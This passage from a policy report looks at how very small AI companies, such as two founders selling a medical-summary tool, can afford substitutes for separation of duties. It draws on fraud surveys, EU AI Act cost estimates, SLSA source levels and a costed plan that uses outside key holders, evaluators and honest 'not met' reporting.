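| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 8% | 32% |

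Tampering with cheques and payments featured in 18% of the fraud cases at small organisations and 8% at larger ones. The Insurance Journal (2008), reporting on an earlier edition, explained that cheque tampering commonly happens where organisations don't separate the duties involved in paying out cash.

Organisations with management review lost a median of $84,000, compared with $186,000 for those without it. Frauds lasted 8 months where there were surprise audits and 16 months where there were none. Neither control needs a large staff, so these figures are encouraging for small firms. But the controls may not have caused the differences, because organisations that review their accounts are probably better run in other ways. The survey also covers only frauds that somebody discovered and an examiner investigated. If small firms call in an examiner only after a serious loss, the survey's median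 will overstate their typical loss.

Frauds by owners and executives cost a median of $475,000 and lasted 23 months, compared with $50,000 and 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. This result may matter more to the two founders, because everyone in their company has an owner's access.

Neither GAO nor ACFE reports separate figures for small AI operators, so their data can't show what a two-person AI company pays for a second key holder, how long it waits for approvals, or how often it locks itself out. Fraud losses are also a poor guide to the harm from a medical summary that leaves out an allergy.

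### Forecasts for the EU's AI Act

Cost estimates for AI itself come mainly from Europe, and they differ by a factor of more than ten. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from CEPS, a research institute that had worked on the European Commission's own cost study, puts a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. This system is the set of procedures that the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that estimates €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff.

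An assessor's fees are much lower. BSI's prices allow a rough calculation for a very small company:

- application fee: €6,535;
- technical documents, data and model: 3 days (the minimum) at €4,356, or €13,068;
- quality management system: 2 days (an assumed figure) at €2,390, or €4,780;
- lowest annual management fee: €2,720.

The total is €27,103, or about €21,700 after the 20% discount. This is roughly consistent with the quotes of €8,000 to €25,000 or more that Wavect reports.

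Most of the gap is the cost of getting a company ready for an assessor, which is separate from the assessor's fee. CEPS stresses that its figure applies in full only to a company with no quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the cost of setting up such a system out of the official estimate because most companies that make AI systems already had one. New two-person companies, which can least afford the extra cost, are probably also the least likely to have one, so the official estimate may have been most misleading for them.

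These figures are all forecasts, quotes or list prices. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and BSI was still waiting for permission to carry out the assessments on its price list. Several sources also have reasons to favor particular figures. The German AI Association (2026) represents companies that would pay, and has complained of "disproportionate burdens" on start-ups. Wavect sells help with compliance, and CEPS was defending its own study against a critic.

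### Thresholds and lighter procedures

Lawmakers can relieve small firms by excusing them from a check or by making the check easier. Sarbanes-Oxley mostly excuses them. Its outside check of a company's controls doesn't apply if the public holds less than $75 million of the company's shares, or less than $700 million if its annual revenue is below $100 million. An "emerging growth company" with revenue below $1.235 billion is also exempt for up to five years. Managers of all these companies must still assess their own controls. Thomson Reuters (2025) reported that in June 2025 a congressional subcommittee was considering a draft bill to raise another size limit, the one that defines "smaller reporting companies", from $250 million to $500 million.

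The Illinois audit law's $500 million revenue threshold also exempts small firms completely. Revenue is easy to check but a poor measure of the harm an AI system could do. The two founders could earn €100,000 a year while handling the records of tens of thousands of patients.

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, so a two-person company that sells a high-risk system must have its conformity assessed like any other company. It can use a simplified form for its technical documentation, and assessors must consider its size when setting fees. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (November 2025) set out plans to extend some of the relief for small firms to "small mid-caps", the next size up.

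The same document summarises a consultation that drew 512 responses. Many small firms asked for guidance, simpler procedures and subsidised assessments, not necessarily changes to the law. Larger businesses were especially keen to postpone the high-risk rules, but almost all the non-governmental organisations that responded opposed a delay. Many associations of small firms wanted the Commission to protect essential rules that kept competition fair.

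A third approach keeps the requirement but accepts a compensating control. The bank examiners' manual allows this for banks with too few staff. Hexatomic's *Periodic unreviewed code triage* discusses a version for research software, where a project may have money for only one maintainer. The maintainer keeps working without a reviewer, and the new code is reviewed later in batches. This can catch mistakes, but users may have been running the faulty code for months by then.

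### The level a sole maintainer can't reach

The software-security standard SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) handles the problem differently. It sets out how to show where a piece of software came from and who could have changed it. SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2 in November of that year, with a new set of levels for source code. SLSA's *Source* defines them:

1. The organisation keeps its code in a version control system, which stores each version separately.
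2. The system preserves the full history and issues tamper-resistant records of who changed what.
3. The system continuously enforces the organisation's own technical rules.
4. Two "trusted persons" agree to every change to protected code before it goes in.

At Level 4, the two trusted people can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must approve the final version, so the author can't add anything after the review. A trusted person must be a human the organisation has authorised, so a sole maintainer can't reach Level 4 and an AI agent can't be the second person.

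An organisation may let a "trusted robot" make some changes without two reviews, such as updates to other software the project uses. This is allowed only if no one person can alter the robot's identity or code. A maintainer who runs the robot alone can alter both, so the exception doesn't apply.

SLSA (2025) explained in April, while the levels were still a draft, why it placed two-party review at the top. The requirement was so controversial in the SLSA community that an earlier attempt to include it had failed. The three people drafting the levels considered it the strongest control against many kinds of source code tampering, but they knew it could be very difficult for small projects. They put it at the top so that a single maintainer could still reach the other three levels without it. To make reviews less of a burden, they suggested that reviewers concentrate on security and skip trivial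 matters such as variable names.

This seems a better compromise than a plain exemption. A sole maintainer gets credit for good work at Level 3, and a customer can see that nobody else had to approve the code. The levels cover source code, so an AI company would also have to record the hash of its model in the same place and make its server load only that file. Otherwise, even if two people reviewed every line of code, one of them could still replace the model alone.

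### For and against exempting small firms

Expensive checks can push small firms out of a market. The Insurance Journal (2006) described a RAND Corporation study of the year after Sarbanes-Oxley became law. Small public companies became 53% more likely, relative to similar foreign companies, to sell themselves to private firms, which the Act didn't cover. The effect appeared only in companies worth less than about $20 million and had disappeared after five quarters.

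Money spent on auditors also can't be spent on the product. GAO cites a study in which companies with lighter obligations invested more in research and development. In testimony to Congress, Allen (2025) presented evidence that compulsory audits of internal controls may reduce innovation at young firms, whatever their size. A further worry in AI is that if only large companies can afford an audit, clinics may have three suppliers to choose from instead of thirty.

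One objection to exempting firms is that nobody outside then checks them. GAO looked at 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts. Among the exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. Because all 100 had made errors, the comparison doesn't show whether exempt companies make them more often.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, has more useful figures. Between 2014 and 2016, about 2.5% of the smallest exempt companies had to make a major correction each year, compared with 2.7% of somewhat larger companies that had the outside check. The rate was 4.0% for emerging growth companies, which are also exempt and generally younger. Inexperience may therefore be a bigger problem than size. A new AI company with two founders is likely to be both small and inexperienced.

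An outside check doesn't guarantee reliable accounts either. In another study that GAO cites, only 34% of the companies with unreliable accounts had received an unfavourable opinion on their controls during the period of the errors or the year before. Cunningham (2025) told the same subcommittee as Allen that a company's accounts can be wrong despite strong controls, or correct despite weak ones. Exempting a company from the outside check therefore removes less protection than it would if the check were reliable.

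An exemption may also cost a company money. GAO found several studies in which emerging growth companies had to sell their shares at lower prices, apparently because investors knew less about them. A clinic might also ask an unaudited supplier for a lower price or more insurance. But investors can choose to take a risk in return for a discount, whereas the clinic's patients get no discount and probably never hear of the supplier. The case for an exemption is therefore weaker for medical AI than for company accounts. Subsidising the check would protect both the patients and the small firm, if somebody is willing to fund it.

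### What the substitutes restore

A small operator can combine several partial substitutes, each of which restores something different.

| Substitute | What it restores | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider holds one key | A veto over each release | Whether the product is any good; lockout |
| Two firms review each other | A second human judgement | Favours between the firms; trade secrets |
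| Public timestamps and witnessed logs | Dates and an unaltered history | Whether the entries are true and complete |
| Delayed changes, with notice to an outsider | A chance to object | Changes go ahead if nobody reads the notice |
| Several firms share an auditor | Expert judgement at a lower price | Waiting times; the same blind spots at every firm |
| An AI verifier with a fresh context | Tests that the author didn't think of | Who controls the verifier |

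**An outside key holder** comes closest to real separation of duties. The main drawback is lockout, which a spare key makes much less likely. Under the rule "the clinic and either founder", with a 5% chance of losing each key, the chance of a lockout was 5.2%. If two people at the clinic each have a key and either one will do, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.05²)², or 0.5%. The chance of a successful theft rises from 0.49% to 0.95%, because a thief can now use either of two keys on each side. Most clinics would probably accept that trade-off.

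**Delayed changes** take effect unless an outsider stops them. The founder requests a change, the outsider gets a message, and the server waits 48 hours before applying it. If the outsider is unreachable 5% of the time, requiring a second key would hold up 5% of good changes, while a delay would let 5% of bad ones through. A delay therefore suits a solo operator whose only willing outsider is a busy friend, but it is a weak protection against somebody who can wait until the friend is on holiday. Something outside the operator's control also has to enforce the wait, or the operator could skip it.

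Requiring an approval or a delay makes urgent repairs awkward. One solution is to let any one person switch the system off immediately, and to require the approval or delay only for switching it on again.

**Reciprocal review** costs no money, but each firm has a reason to go easy on a reviewer that will soon judge its own work. The die game suggests that two people who both gain from a false report may be less honest than one person alone. Three firms could form a ring, with each reviewing the next, so that no pair could trade favours directly, though all three could still agree to be lenient. The firms best able to understand each other's products are also likely to be competitors.

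**Sharing an auditor** spreads the fixed cost across firms. Suppose an auditor needs ten days to learn how to test medical summaries in general and three days for each product. One firm alone would pay for 13 days. Ten firms together would pay for 40 days (10 + 10 × 3), or four each. At BSI's standard rate, before any discount, that is about €17,400 per firm instead of €56,600. If a trade body or a group of clinics chose the auditor and collected the fees, the firms would also lose the power to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. But somebody has to organise the pool. Hexatomic discusses a shared pool of volunteer code reviewers and leaves open who would run or fund it.

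An AI verifier is probably the cheapest way to find more faults, using roughly 67,000 to 126,000 tokens per program in Sion and April's experiment. Reading its objections takes the most effort, because some of them will be wrong. If the solo operator runs the verifier, it improves testing but does not count as a second party.

### What a solo operator should report as unmet

Outsiders can fill many of the gaps, and timestamps and witnesses may cost little. But a solo operator without a regular outside partner still can't meet these requirements:

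- that no one person can change the live system;
- that somebody other than the author reviewed each change before release;
- that a qualified person with no stake in the result judged the tests;
- that somebody else can repair the system or shut it down if the operator is ill.

Another requirement, proof that the operator left out no private tests, is out of reach even with a partner.

The honest course for a small operator is to list the separation requirements it can't meet and mark them as unmet. Sion and April propose an assurance report that gives each requirement a status (verified, partially verified, violated or not verified), describes the evidence, and lists what the verifier didn't examine. They oppose a single overall score because there is no sound basis for combining such different kinds of evidence. A score would also let an operator offset the lack of a second person with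 good marks for timestamps.

A solo operator also needs a "not met" status. "Not verified" means that nobody knows whether the requirement holds, but a person who holds the only key knows that there is no second key holder.

| Requirement | Status | What to tell the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The test results existed before release | Verified | An outside authority timestamped them on 3 March |
| Two people approve each release | Not met | The owner can release alone; an outsider gets 48 hours' notice |
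| A disinterested expert judged the tests | Not met | The owner wrote and marked them, with help from an AI verifier |
| The customer has seen every test result | Not verified | Nobody can rule out private tests |

The second line lists the compensating control, but not as a second approval. Financial regulators use a simple version of this approach. Since April 2020, the annual report form for American companies has included a box showing whether an auditor tested the company's controls, so investors can see when an exempt company has paid for the check voluntarily.

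The report should also give dates. Under SLSA, a claim about a control covers only the versions made since the control took effect. If the organisation switches the control off, the claim must restart from a later version. So a solo operator whose outside approver was away in August shouldn't claim a full year of two-person approval.

### A costed plan for the two founders

The founders have an advantage over a solo operator because there are two of them, but both built the product and profit from it. The following plan, which assumes 12 releases a year, adds one outsider who holds a key and another who gives a professional opinion.

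The clinic chooses an independent engineer and a separate evaluator, and the founders pay both a fixed sum in advance. The engineer holds the clinic's key, reads the AI verifier's objections and approves or refuses each release. The clinic's manager keeps a spare key. The evaluator tests the product once a year, and a second expert re-marks a random fifth of the answers. The founders run the model on attested hardware, which provides proof of which file the server has loaded. Either founder can switch the tool off alone, but switching it back on requires the clinic's key.

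| Item | Calculation | First year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | 3 days at €4,356, less 20% | €10,454 | BSI's price; time assumed |
| Second marking | Half a day at the same rate | €1,742 | BSI's price; time assumed |
| Independent engineer | 52 hours at €100 | €5,200 | Assumed |
| Attested hardware | 5% on top of €18,000 rent | €900 | Overhead from the Google pilot; rent assumed |
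| Four security keys | €50 each | €200 | Assumed |
| Timestamps and log storage | One year | €300 | Assumed |
| AI verifier | 12 × 126,000 tokens at €10 per million | €15 | Tokens from Sion and April; price assumed |
| Founders' own time | 21 days at €400 | €8,400 | Assumed |
| **Total** | | **€27,211** | |

The engineer's 52 hours are three hours for each release plus two days to inspect the software that loads the model. The founders need 15 days to set everything up and half a day for each release. The cost would fall to about €19,400 in later years, which would not include the set-up, the new keys or the inspection.

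BSI's day rate is for official assessments, so it is only a benchmark for a private evaluator, who might charge less. The number of days matters more than the rate. If the evaluator needed ten days instead of three, the first year would cost about €51,600. Tokens could also become expensive if the AI had to read long records. METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of tokens, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

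Of the €18,811 the founders would pay others in the first year, about €17,400, or 92%, would be for people's time. The keys, timestamps, attestation and AI verifier together would cost about €1,400, so cheaper cryptography would make little difference to the total. Sharing the people among clinics would help much more. If each clinic pays €24,000 a year (another assumption), the plan would cost more than the revenue from the first clinic, but about 11% of the revenue from ten clinics that accept the same engineer and the same evaluation.

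Until they can afford the full plan, the founders could start with the cheap items and ask a member of the clinic's staff to hold the key. That person could stop one founder from acting alone but probably couldn't judge the model, so the founders would have to mark expert evaluation as "not met". With the full plan, they could change that entry but would still have to mark the completeness of their test results as "not verified".
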